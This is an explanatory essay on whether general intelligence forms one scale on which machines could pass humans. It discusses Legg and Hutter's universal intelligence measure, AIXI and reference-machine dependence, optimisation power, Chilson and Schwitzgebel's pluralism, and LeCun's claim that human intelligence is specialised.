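# Is general intelligence a single scale on which machines could pass humans, or a notion tied to human life?

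## What it would mean for a machine to pass human intelligence

General intelligence is the ability to learn, reason and solve problems across many kinds of task. Psychologists study it as a trait in which people differ. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) treat it as a goal, and usually use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean an AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, though definitions differ. Many of these researchers expect machines to reach that level and then pass it. Whether "passing" makes sense depends on what intelligence is. On one account, it is a capacity to reach goals, which anything could have to any degree, so machines could rank above people on the same scale. On a rival account, "intelligence" is a word people use to judge and describe themselves, and there is no scale outside human life on which machines could pass them.

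In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave people far behind. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, thinks Good may have been the first to set out this argument.

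The philosopher Bostrom prefers the word superintelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, give his definition as an intellect whose cognitive performance is far better than that of humans "in virtually all domains of interest". An earlier version, in his *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, requires outperforming the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. That excludes IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which was good at one game, as well as corporations and the scientific community. Such groups do things no individual could, but they are too loosely joined to count as one intellect, and they do worse than a single person in many fields, such as holding a live conversation.

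Both men compare machines with people activity by activity, and neither definition mentions a scale. Forecasters usually say something shorter, that machines will become smarter than people, and that short sentence can contain five separate claims:

1. Intelligence exists apart from human judgement.
2. All intelligent things fall in one order, from less to more intelligent (the single-scale claim).
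3. The differences between them are amounts, so it makes sense to ask how much more intelligent one is.
4. Humans sit at a point in the order.
5. Machines can go beyond that point.

Bostrom's best-known image for the forecast combines all five claims. He pictures AI as a train and human-level intelligence as one stop, "Humanville Station", which he expects the train to rush through without slowing. A railway has one track, distances in miles, and a fixed place for each station, and it exists whether or not anyone is looking. But a person can accept some of the claims and reject others, and much of the dispute about machine intelligence comes from people who reject different ones.

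### Universal or human, one scale or many

The capacity view is that intelligence is a general ability to reach goals, which can be defined without reference to humans. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) start from this view in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report. They rely on a measure by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks, to place human-level AI and superintelligence on one continuum. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) takes a similar approach and cites a 1951 letter in which Turing called the difference between machine and brain "largely a quantitative matter".

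On the human-concept view, the word "intelligence" gets its meaning from human judgement or human life, so it names no universal quantity. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (2013) reports the common charge that intelligence is a human construct aimed at humans. Similarly, a botanist could learn everything about a plant's cells and still not know whether it is a weed, because that depends on what gardeners want. Someone who thinks of intelligence this way can grant that a chess program beats every champion, but denies that such victories add up to the program or its successors having more of some single thing than people have.

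It is easy to run this disagreement together with the one about the single scale. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, sort AI researchers into realists, who believe in a single universal capacity that one can measure in any system, and pluralists, who believe in diverse capacities bound to their contexts. In a footnote they concede that "intelligence is real" and "intelligence is one thing" are separable commitments, and say they join the two because AI researchers tend to hold both. Pulling apart "universal or human" and "one scale or many" leaves four positions:

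| | One scale | Many dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| **Universal** | Every possible agent gets one score, as on Legg and Hutter's measure | Anything can be intelligent, but in many respects that no single ranking captures |
| **Tied to humans** | One number, defined by comparison with a human population, as with IQ | Several human excellences, such as wit and good judgement, with no common measure |

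Chilson and Schwitzgebel hold the universal, many-dimensional position. They define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information, a definition that does not mention people. But there are a great many possible goals and environments, and they see no privileged way to sort and weigh them. Humans fail at most of them. For example, people cannot sense electrical fields in water, and almost any human plan fails in the deep sea. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) likewise puts a bacterium, an immune system, a crow, a child and a language model in different regions of one many-dimensional space.

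IQ shows the opposite combination. *AI Evaluation* (2014) explains that testers set the adult average at 100 and the standard deviation (the typical spread around the average) at 15, assuming that scores follow a bell curve. Even a question's difficulty is defined by how people do on it, not by the question itself. So an IQ of 130 means a score two standard deviations above the average of some group of adults, and the same answers would earn a different IQ against a different group.

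A program can still take an IQ test, and *AI Evaluation* lists a rudimentary program that scored 108 on one and 84 on another. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) points out that such tests rely on the assumption that whoever takes them is more than a collection of special routines for answering IQ questions. That assumption is safe for a person, or even an ape, but it may be false for a computer, which could get a respectable score and be almost useless at everything else.

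The remaining position, that intelligence is tied to human life and has many dimensions, is perhaps closest to how people talk when they are not thinking about tests. They call one friend clever with money and another clever with people, and feel no need to say who is cleverer.

### Dominance and composite scores

To see what it takes to put things in one order, suppose three systems take two tests, each marked out of 100.

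| System | Task 1 | Task 2 | Equal weights | Weights of 20% and 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | 65 | 50 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| C | 50 | 30 | 40 | 34 |

One system dominates another if it does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. If systems A and B both dominate C, but A does better than B on task 1 and B does better than A on task 2, then dominance alone ranks both above C but does not rank A against B.

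A composite score avoids this by weighting the score on each task and adding the results, so that every system gets one number. With equal weights, A leads B by 65 to 60. With 20 per cent of the weight on task 1 and 80 per cent on task 2, B leads by 60 to 50. The two tie when task 1 carries 40 per cent of the weight, and A leads when it carries more. C comes last as long as no weight is negative, because it scores lowest on every task.

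The scores don't determine how much weight each task should get. The ranking also depends on how the tasks are marked. If the examiners had marked task 2 out of 200, A would have scored 80 on it and B 120, and B would lead on equal weights by 90 to 85. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that for any formula that assigns a system a level of general intelligence, someone could write another that is about as plausible and gives a very different result. One reply is that a purpose can fix the weights. For example, an employer who needs task 2 done should choose B. That ranking is valid, but it ranks the systems for a job, and the single-scale claim was about intelligence as such. Legg and Hutter's reply is more ambitious because they weight tasks by simplicity rather than by anyone's purpose.

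The same problem arises with ordinary adjectives such as "healthier", which D'Ambrosio and Hedden discuss in *Multidimensional Adjectives*. Suppose one person has a strong heart and bad joints, and another has the reverse. Some philosophers conclude that neither is at least as healthy as the other. D'Ambrosio and Hedden are more sympathetic to the view that one must be at least as healthy as the other, but that it is vague which, because there are several acceptable ways to combine the dimensions of health. Applied to A and B, the first view makes the single-scale claim false. The second preserves only a weak version of the claim, in which A and B have an order but the meaning of "intelligent" does not settle what it is.

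Good's definition avoids the need to weight different abilities, because it requires a machine to beat every person at every intellectual activity. Yudkowsky sets a similar standard in the wiki entry *Superintelligent*. In each cognitive domain, the machine must either beat all humans by a significant margin or play perfectly. The second option covers games like tic-tac-toe, where even perfect play cannot beat a careful human.

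Bostrom's "virtually all" is looser, and it makes the result depend again on how domains are weighted, because one has to count domains to know whether a machine wins in virtually all of them. A machine that beats people at everything except work with the hands fails in one domain of thirty if manual skill counts as a single domain, but in ten of thirty-nine if manual skill is divided into ten crafts.

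Weights matter even more for judging progress toward superintelligence than for judging superintelligence itself. In 2014 Bostrom wrote, in a passage that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, that the most advanced AI was "far below the human baseline on any reasonable metric" of general intellectual ability. This was a safe claim because AI then stood to people roughly as C stands to B, so the choice of metric hardly mattered. But Genewein and colleagues describe current AI models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough, a mixture that researchers call jaggedness. When a machine's strengths and weaknesses compare with people's as A's do with B's, reasonable metrics can produce different rankings, and so different dates for the arrival of human-level AI.

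### Amounts, and the human mark

We can rank things without being able to say how much they differ. In *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, Hedden and Nebel (2024) set out the standard distinctions between scales. An ordinal scale gives only the order, like the finishing places in a race. An interval scale also lets us compare differences. In degrees Celsius, the step from 10 to 20 equals the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because the zero is arbitrary. A ratio scale, such as the one for mass, has a real zero, so "twice as much" makes sense.

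People who forecast AI progress tend to mix claims that require different kinds of scale. "More intelligent than any human" requires only an order, "as far above us as we are above mice" requires an interval scale, and "a thousand times smarter" requires a ratio scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel observe that nobody can speak of intelligence growing exponentially without a linear order to put on the vertical axis, but an order alone isn't enough. Replacing every score with its logarithm keeps the ranking the same but turns the exponential curve into a straight line, and if intelligence has only an order, there is no fact about which graph is right.

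Combining different aspects of intelligence into one ranking is harder if some can be measured in amounts and others can only be ranked. A theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya shows that no rule for combining such a mixture satisfies a set of plausible conditions. Hedden and Nebel think the theorem relies on too strict an idea of how measurement limits the ways of combining, and that the problem can therefore be avoided. They do not offer a formula of their own, and doubt that one method would suit every concept.

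Humans vary in ability, and they also work in groups and with tools, so a forecaster has to choose which level of human performance a machine must pass. Good chose the cleverest individual. Genewein and colleagues put AGI at the level of today's median person on most cognitive tasks. Their artificial superintelligence (ASI) must reliably outdo tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and must do it perhaps ten times faster. They allow the experts only the technology of 2010. Without some such limit, humans could match any ASI at anything by first building an ASI and then asking it. A machine could be well past the lowest of these levels and far below the highest, so whether it is "smarter than people" depends on which people one means.

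AGI and ASI are both defined relative to human performance, even though the continuum on which they are marked is supposed to be universal. Genewein and colleagues accept this, and their ASI has to excel in domains "of human interest and activity". Bostrom's phrase "domains of interest" leaves open whose interest is meant. A defender of the capacity view can answer that temperature is real even though the Celsius scale takes its zero from the freezing point of water. That answer works if intelligence is also a real quantity, which the human-concept view denies.

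Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if one counts large groups of AI systems working together. More computing power gives AI systems more speed and memory, and engineers can make as many copies of a trained system, with everything it has learned, as they have hardware to run. Brains do not scale in this way. Someone who rejects the idea of a single scale of intelligence can accept all of these as reasons to expect machines to do better than humans at a great many tasks.

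The definitions above concern what a machine can do. Whether it is conscious, meaning whether it has experiences at all, is a separate question. *AI as IA* (2025) quotes Bostrom's remark that his definition is "noncommittal regarding qualia", the felt qualities of experience, and *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* leaves consciousness out of its scope. Under these definitions, a machine could outdo people at everything without feeling anything, and an animal that fails nearly every test may still feel a good deal. Some philosophers suspect that "conscious" is also a word with which people describe themselves, but one can hold that view of either consciousness or intelligence without holding it of the other.

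## Intelligence defined as the ability to reach goals in many environments

The capacity view needs a definition of intelligence that does not refer to humans, and the most developed one comes from the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006), they looked for what psychologists' definitions of human intelligence share. Most describe something that acts, a goal it can reach or miss, and a variety of situations it cannot fully foresee. Legg and Hutter summarized these features by saying that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", then defined each part mathematically. The resulting measure, universal intelligence, gives every possible agent a single number.

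### Agents, environments and rewards

An agent is anything that receives information and chooses actions. Formally, it is a rule that takes the whole history so far and gives a probability for each action the agent might take next. The definition doesn't depend on what happens inside the agent, so a program, a dog and a person pressing buttons can all be agents. An environment is a similar rule that takes the history so far and gives a probability for each thing the agent might observe next.

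With each observation, the environment sends the agent a reward, a number between 0 and 1 that indicates how good the agent's situation is. A universal measure can't assume that agents understand language, so testers use rewards to convey goals, as animal trainers do with treats. In a narrow sense the agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as it can, but a tester can attach the reward to winning a game, solving a puzzle or almost anything else.

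The longer version of the paper, *Universal Intelligence* (2007), gives the example of a game with two coins. In each round the player guesses how many heads will come up, and earns a reward for guessing right. If the coins are fair, one head comes up half the time, and no heads and two heads a quarter of the time each, so the best strategy is to guess one head every time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will notice after a while and change the guess.

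An agent's result in an environment is its expected total reward, the average over all the ways the interaction could go. The measure includes only environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1. Suppose a right guess in the coin game earns 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on. An agent that always guesses one head has an expected total of 0.5, one that always guesses no heads has 0.25, and one that guesses at random has about 0.33.

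This limit on rewards also addresses how to weigh early rewards against later ones. One agent might earn 0.9 in every round, while another explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds the first leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 the second leads by 936 to 900. Which agent is better depends on how much later rewards count. Legg and Hutter did not want a separate setting for patience, so they let each environment determine how fast its rewards shrink.

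### Why simple environments count for more

The measure covers every computable environment, meaning one whose probabilities a computer program could work out. There are infinitely many, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler ones, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests already rely on this principle. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10, although a more complicated formula also produces 2, 4, 6, 8 and then gives 58. An agent that expects simple patterns will do well in simple environments, which count more toward its score.

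Such an agent can still be unlucky. In one example from *Universal Intelligence*, a man lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or No?" about each, handing over the note if the player says yes. By the thirteenth note, an intelligent player will have learned to say yes every time, but the man shoots anyone who says yes to that note. A player who missed the pattern might say no and survive. We would not call that player more intelligent. The measure averages over many environments and gives the simplest ones the most weight, so such rare cases do not determine the score.

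Legg and Hutter measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given thing. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. A trillion random digits almost certainly have high complexity, because no program much shorter than the string will produce them. The complexity of an environment is the length of the shortest program that describes how it behaves. Complexity differs from difficulty, because a very complex environment could still give the full reward whatever the agent does.

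An environment of complexity K gets a weight of 2 to the power of minus K, so each extra bit halves the weight. To find an agent's universal intelligence, multiply its expected reward in each environment by that environment's weight, and add up the results:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ stands for each computable environment in turn, K(μ) is that environment's complexity, V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in it, and Υ is the score.

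The real sum has infinitely many terms, but an invented example with three environments shows how it behaves.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Reward of agent P | Reward of agent Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 4 bits | 1/16 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 bits | 1/32 | 1 | 0 |
| **Weighted total** | | | **0.219** | **0.225** |

Agent Q wins, even though it gets nothing in two of the three environments, because the first environment has more than twice the weight of the other two combined.

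The full measure also favors simple environments. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those of 100 bits or less. A hundred bits is about a dozen typed characters, and the rules of chess take more than that to write in an ordinary programming language. Defenders can reply that an agent must be good at finding patterns to do well in nearly all simple environments, and that this skill is useful in complex ones too. They may be right, but the formula does not guarantee that an agent with a high score will do well in complex environments.

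### AIXI and the agents below it

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter devised, gets the highest possible score. It starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is, and gives simpler environments a higher starting probability. As observations come in, AIXI shifts probability towards the hypotheses that predicted them. Before each action, it calculates the expected reward of every possible plan across all the remaining hypotheses, then takes the first step of the plan with the highest.

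AIXI has the highest universal intelligence almost by definition, because universal intelligence is an average of rewards across environments, weighted towards simpler ones, and AIXI chooses its actions to maximise that average. Genewein and colleagues point out that a more specialised algorithm may still beat AIXI on a particular set of tests, and that AIXI is sure to overtake it only as the tests become broad enough. The framework also depends less on rewards than it seems to. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes versions of AIXI that replace rewards with other goals, provided that the goals meet a mathematical condition called continuity.

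No computer can run AIXI or work out an agent's exact score, because no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general. Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, say they do not use the score literally, but only to support their idea of a continuum with AIXI at its far end.

The measure seems to put simple agents in a sensible order. An agent that acts at random scores low. Deep Blue also scores very low, because it can only play chess, which has a small weight. Legg and Hutter argue that even a crude learner would score higher. This learner keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed, and nine times in ten it picks the action with the best record. A better version remembers two steps instead of one, so it can discover, for example, that alternating between two actions brings reward. A still better one also looks two steps ahead. At the bottom of a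 playground slide, it will give up a small reward for resting and climb the ladder, because sliding down brings sixteen times as much.

Nobody knows where people belong in this order. Human brains are specialised for processing input from human senses, and *Universal Intelligence* raises the possibility that people don't score very highly compared with some learning algorithms. So the measure defines what it would mean for machines to pass humans, but we can't yet use it to tell whether they have.

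### How the choice of machine changes the ranking

The length of a program depends on its language. A task that takes one line in one language may take a page in another. Kolmogorov complexity therefore needs a fixed "reference machine", an idealised computer that can run any program and here serves as the language. The formula does not determine which machine to use.

In the invented example, suppose another machine swaps the complexities of the first two environments, so that the first takes 4 bits and the second takes 2. The agents behave as before, but P now beats Q by 0.313 to 0.056. Even raising only the first environment's complexity from 2 bits to 3 would reverse the order, with P winning by 0.156 to 0.113.

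A theorem limits how much complexities can differ between reference machines. Any reference machine can simulate any other by first running a translation program, so switching machines changes every complexity by at most the length of that program. Legg and Hutter describe this limit as partial protection, and acknowledge that the relative intelligence of two agents can still change. A 20-bit translation program, for instance, allows a weight to change by a factor of about a million.

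In the long run, the choice of machine hardly matters for pure prediction, because a predictor that starts with the wrong one makes only a limited number of extra mistakes. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that no such guarantee holds for agents that act, because an agent learns only about the things it tries.

Their proof uses what they call a dogmatic prior. For any strategy that a computer could follow, such as doing nothing, one can build a reference machine on which a very short program describes a trap. The trap behaves like an ordinary mixture of environments until the agent departs from the strategy, after which the agent gets no reward. An AIXI that uses this machine gives the trap a high probability, so it sticks to the strategy unless it expects almost no reward that way. It never finds out whether the trap is real, because that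 would require departing from the strategy. Ten years later, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still used the dogmatic prior as its main example of how AIXI can fail to learn to act well.

Three results about universal intelligence follow:

- An AIXI built on one machine can score as close as you like to the minimum when another machine does the measuring.
- The same happens if AIXI stays fixed and only the measure changes. One can put nearly all the weight on an environment in which AIXI's first move leads to zero reward forever and any other first move leads to the maximum.
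- Any strategy that a computer could follow, including doing nothing, comes as close as you like to the top of the scale on some machine.

Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective", even though Hutter is one of its two inventors. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) had already made the similar point that, for any environment you choose, there is a reference machine on which every agent's score is almost exactly its result in that one environment.

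### Attempts to settle on one machine

The machines in these proofs are contrived, and Leike and Hutter themselves call them unnatural. If all the natural machines gave roughly the same ranking, the capacity view could still hold despite the theorem. But it is hard to say which machines are natural.

Legg and Hutter suggested allowing only machines with few internal states and symbols. They expected that switching between two such machines would make little difference for highly intelligent agents, though they thought it could matter for agents simpler than the machine. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) offers a little evidence for this. It reports a practical test that draws random programs from BF, a language with only a handful of commands. The test gave sensible results, and minor changes to the language did not alter their general pattern. But the researchers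 tried no machine other than BF, and they describe their result as a single data point.

Another idea is to favour machines that other machines can imitate with short programs. Markus Müller tried to make this precise and found that the calculation does not converge. One could instead require short translators to and from a standard machine, but someone would have to choose the standard. Even then, the requirement might not exclude the bad machines, because by Leike and Hutter's figures, a dogmatic machine that sticks to its strategy whenever its expected reward exceeds a thousandth of the maximum needs only about 10 extra bits to imitate a good machine.

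Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, proposed a different restriction. They allow punishments as well as rewards, and require every environment to be exactly as complex as the same environment with rewards and punishments swapped. An agent that ignores rewards then scores zero, and one that seeks out punishment gets a negative score. This gives the scale a natural zero, which it previously lacked. The restriction does much less to determine how agents above zero rank, because the same paper shows that almost any reference machine can be converted into a symmetric one.

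People could perhaps agree on a reference machine, but that would help less with ranking agents than it seems to, because the choice of machine can change which of two agents is more intelligent. Choosing Celsius to measure temperature, by comparison, doesn't change which of two rooms is warmer. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) recommends looking for a "Schelling point", a choice people would converge on without negotiating, and argues that the exact choice matters little as long as a few important programs are short on it. But that paper is about prediction, where the effects of the choice stay within fixed limits.

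Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that the choice may cause problems in practice as well as in theory. They also consider limiting the measure to tasks of "current and future human interest", or giving such tasks extra weight. Either change would make the score more relevant to the world we live in. But it would remove the measure's main attraction for the capacity view, which was that people had no part in defining it.

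Alexander and Hutter mention a more relaxed view that treats the dependence on a machine as a virtue. Different machines would then measure different kinds of intelligence, and a machine on which chess-like environments had the shortest programs would measure chess intelligence. I think this is the most natural way to read the mathematics, but it abandons the single-scale claim, because each machine has its own scale and there is no overall ranking.

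### Optimisation power

Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposes another measure that does not mention people. He reasons that an intelligent agent steers the world towards outcomes it prefers, and that hitting a small target is more impressive than hitting a large one. So he counts the outcomes the agent likes at least as much as the one it achieved, and divides by the number of possible outcomes. The smaller the fraction, the greater the optimisation power. Its value in bits is the number of times the whole range of outcomes must be halved to reach that fraction. Achieving the second best of eight outcomes takes 2 bits, because two of the eight are at least that good. Achieving an outcome in the best 1 in 1,024 takes 10 bits.

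The number of bits depends on how the agent ranks outcomes. Suppose there are 1,024 possible outcomes and an agent brings about its favourite, which scores 10 bits. If we had the agent's preferences reversed, the same outcome would rank last and score 0 bits. This problem is limited because observers can often infer what an agent wants from what it does, then check whether that helps them predict what it does next.

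How to count outcomes is a harder question. Suppose there are 1,024 outcomes, and the agent's favourite is getting a cup of tea. If we then distinguish 1,024 positions of the cup that the agent doesn't care about, there are 2,047 outcomes, and 1,024 of them tie for best. Getting the tea now counts as about 1 bit instead of 10.

One way to avoid this is to use probabilities instead of counting. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 review, describes measuring how likely a result at least this good would have been if the agent had done nothing or had taken some default action. The position of the cup then makes no difference, because splitting an outcome into parts does not change its total probability. But this approach requires specifying what would have happened by default, and a reader of the review objected that this is the whole problem. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard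 in a desert, and the measure can reflect this only if we already know how likely tacos are in each place.

Neither version measures how much better one outcome is than another, either. The second best of three outcomes gets the same number of bits whether it is nearly as good as the best or nearly as bad as the worst. The review examines ways to include the sizes of these differences, and shows that one promising formula fails if someone adds a terrible outcome that had no chance of happening. The agent then gets nearly all the available credit just for avoiding that outcome, and almost none for what it achieved.

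Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", so even a perfect count of bits would not measure it, and he doesn't claim it would. "Efficient" matters because wealth and power also help people hit small targets, and "cross-domain" matters because a chess program can find extremely good moves and still be useless at everything else. To combine bits from chess, medicine and conversation into one number, we have to decide how much each domain counts, and optimisation power provides no way to decide this.

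### Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection

Chilson and Schwitzgebel share the goal-based definition, but deny that anyone can weigh goals and environments against each other without making arbitrary choices. They imagine building a general score by dividing all cognitive work into types of task, giving each type a weight, measuring how well a system does at each, and combining the results, perhaps with a formula that penalises failure at something important. Each step can reasonably be done in many ways, so they think every such formula has an alternative that is about as plausible. The problem would be smaller if all the abilities rested on one underlying capacity, but they doubt that seeing, grasping objects, understanding speech and solving verbal puzzles share one.

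Chilson and Schwitzgebel therefore conclude that there is no particular level at which a machine becomes equal to a human. If intelligence were one scale, a machine that went from below us to above us would have to pass our level, just as a climber has to pass the three-quarter mark on the way to a summit. But they compare intelligence to a mountain with no well-defined summit and no three-quarter mark.

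Chilson and Schwitzgebel distinguish "familiar" from "strange" intelligence instead of using a single scale. An intelligence is familiar to the degree that it resembles ours, either in what it does or in how it does it. AI is strange because its abilities are uneven and it makes mistakes that few people would make. For example, researchers can make a program misidentify an image by altering it in ways that no person would notice. Some critics conclude that the program never understood the image. Chilson and Schwitzgebel answer that people fall for optical illusions, which might look just as ridiculous to a being that was immune to them. Neither one absurd mistake nor one excellent IQ score shows whether a system has general intelligence.

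This is good advice for anyone who tests AI, and it does not depend on the stronger claim that every general score is arbitrary. They also expect people to keep some advantages over machines as long as the two work differently. That is a prediction about technology, and it does not follow from ability having many dimensions, because one system could still lead on all of them.

### Where arbitrary weights stop mattering

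Chilson and Schwitzgebel say every score is arbitrary, but some rankings may be less so. The clearest case should be when one system does at least as well as another on every task and better on at least one. That system ranks higher however we weight the tasks, as long as each has some weight, so we only have to choose which tasks to include.

That choice is essential, which is a problem for the capacity view. Leike and Hutter also proved that when the list contains every computable environment, no agent dominates any other. For any two agents that behave differently, some environment leads both to the point where they first act differently, then gives the maximum reward forever for one agent's choice and nothing for the other's. Another environment does the opposite. So even AIXI does not dominate an agent that does nothing. An agent can dominate others only on a shorter list, and to shorten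 the list we have to say which environments matter.

Still, it is much easier to agree on a rough list of tasks, or on rough limits for their weights, than on exact weights. In the invented example neither P nor Q dominates, but P comes out ahead whenever the first environment has less than about 71 per cent of the total weight. The first reference machine happened to give it 73 per cent. Someone who thinks that no single environment should count for more than half can therefore rank P above Q without knowing the right weights.

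Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves make such a judgement when they say that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". If nearly all plausible measures rank two systems the same way, the comparison isn't arbitrary, even if each measure gives a different number. Their argument counts against precise scores and against the claim that every pair of systems has a definite order, but it doesn't show that no system is more intelligent than any other.

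Simplicity is a principled way to weight environments, but there are others. We could weight them by how often agents on Earth meet them, or by how much success in them matters to someone. An agent that doesn't know what kind of world it is in has good reason to use Occam's razor. It is less clear why an observer who knows a good deal about this world should use it to compare the agents in it. And until someone finds a natural reference machine, even simplicity does not determine a single set of weights.

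How often plausible weightings rank systems in the same order depends on how abilities are correlated. If systems that do well at one task usually do well at the others, most reasonable weightings will produce much the same order. If strengths in some areas come with weaknesses in others, the order will change with the weights. We can't learn from the mathematics which of these is true of people, animals or machines.

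## Whether human intelligence is general or specialised

Researchers usually treat people as the example of general intelligence, so they count a machine as general if it matches people. In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and our sense that it is general is an illusion.

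Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from, but still called brains "extremely general" because "in the Turing Machine sense" such a system can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

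They also disagreed about chess. LeCun said that people are terrible at it because they lack the memory to explore the tree of possible moves. Hassabis found it amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess, along with science and the 747.

### Carlsen and the blind spots

Two months later, LeCun and three co-authors set out his side at length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They distinguish two reasons for calling people general. One is that an average educated adult can do many different things, such as planning, walking and abstract reasoning. The other is that people can specialise in anything, whether medicine, plumbing or chess. They think both reasons are circular, because "many things" and "anything" cover only what people can do.

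Goldfeder and colleagues' main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player of all time. Carlsen shows how far a person can adapt to chess, yet it is no longer hard to write a program that plays much better. They conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards. LeCun makes the same point in an interview with James Manyika of Google, *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), where he says that if people had general intelligence, a $30 gadget would not beat them at chess.

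Being "good at chess", like being tall, is relative. Magnus Carlsen is superb compared with other people but weak compared with chess computers. His example shows that people can be far from the limit of what is possible, even in a game they invented and have studied for centuries. It is less relevant to whether human intelligence is general, which depends on how many things people can do, not on how close they come to the best possible performance. Someone who plays chess badly but can also cook, drive and argue has a wider range than a program that beats everyone at chess.

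Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that we feel general only because we cannot perceive our blind spots. LeCun gave an example in an earlier interview, the AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun*. He imagined cutting the roughly one million nerve fibres that run from each eye to an infant's brain and inserting a device that shuffled the signals, always in the same way. The brain would receive the same information, but signals from neighbouring points in a scene would reach distant parts of the visual cortex, where connections are mostly local. LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people. By contrast, an artificial neural network that connects every input to every unit learns shuffled pictures exactly as well as ordinary ones, but it usually needs more examples than a locally connected network to learn the ordinary ones. Human vision works so well partly because it is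 built for a world in which nearby points tend to belong together.

The argument is right that feeling general is not evidence of being general. But people have discovered many of their blind spots and found ways around some of them. Nobody can see infrared light or picture a four-dimensional shape, but engineers build infrared cameras and mathematicians do algebra in four dimensions. LeCun would answer that the blind spots we know about are a small sample. He suggests that gas molecules may move in highly structured ways that we are not wired to perceive and simply call heat. He may be right, but the suggestion is inherently hard to check.

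### The no-free-lunch theorem

LeCun and his co-authors also appeal to a theorem that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It concerns algorithms that search for a good input to an unknown function by trying one input at a time. Any two of these algorithms that never try the same input twice do equally well on average across all possible functions.

To see why, suppose there are three inputs, a, b and c, and a function gives each of them the value 0 or 1. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 such functions. An algorithm has two tries to find an input with the value 1. The table compares an algorithm that tries a and then b with one that tries c and then b.

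| Value at a | Value at b | Value at c | Tries a, then b | Tries c, then b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | fails | fails |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | fails | finds a 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | finds a 1 | finds a 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | finds a 1 | finds a 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | finds a 1 | fails |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | finds a 1 | finds a 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | finds a 1 | finds a 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | finds a 1 | finds a 1 |

Both succeed in six cases out of eight, and so does every other algorithm that doesn't repeat itself. Whichever input it tries first, the value there is 1 in four of the eight functions. In the other four, it tries one of the two remaining inputs, and whichever it picks, the value is 1 in two of those four functions, which brings the total to six. No strategy can do better, because when all functions count equally, the value at one input gives no information about the values at the others.

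Now suppose that values never fall from a to b to c. Only four functions are left: 000, 001, 011 and 111. An algorithm that tries c first finds a 1 in all three functions that contain one, while an algorithm that tries a and then b finds a 1 in only two. When the functions have some structure, one strategy can be better than another.

The theorem therefore depends on counting all functions equally, and most functions are noise. Fewer than one in 500 strings of zeros and ones of a given length can come from a program at least ten bits shorter than the string. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the assumption behind such theorems absurd for real situations, because our world is "massively structured". *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the learning problems people care about share a lot of structure, which neural networks happen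 to suit.

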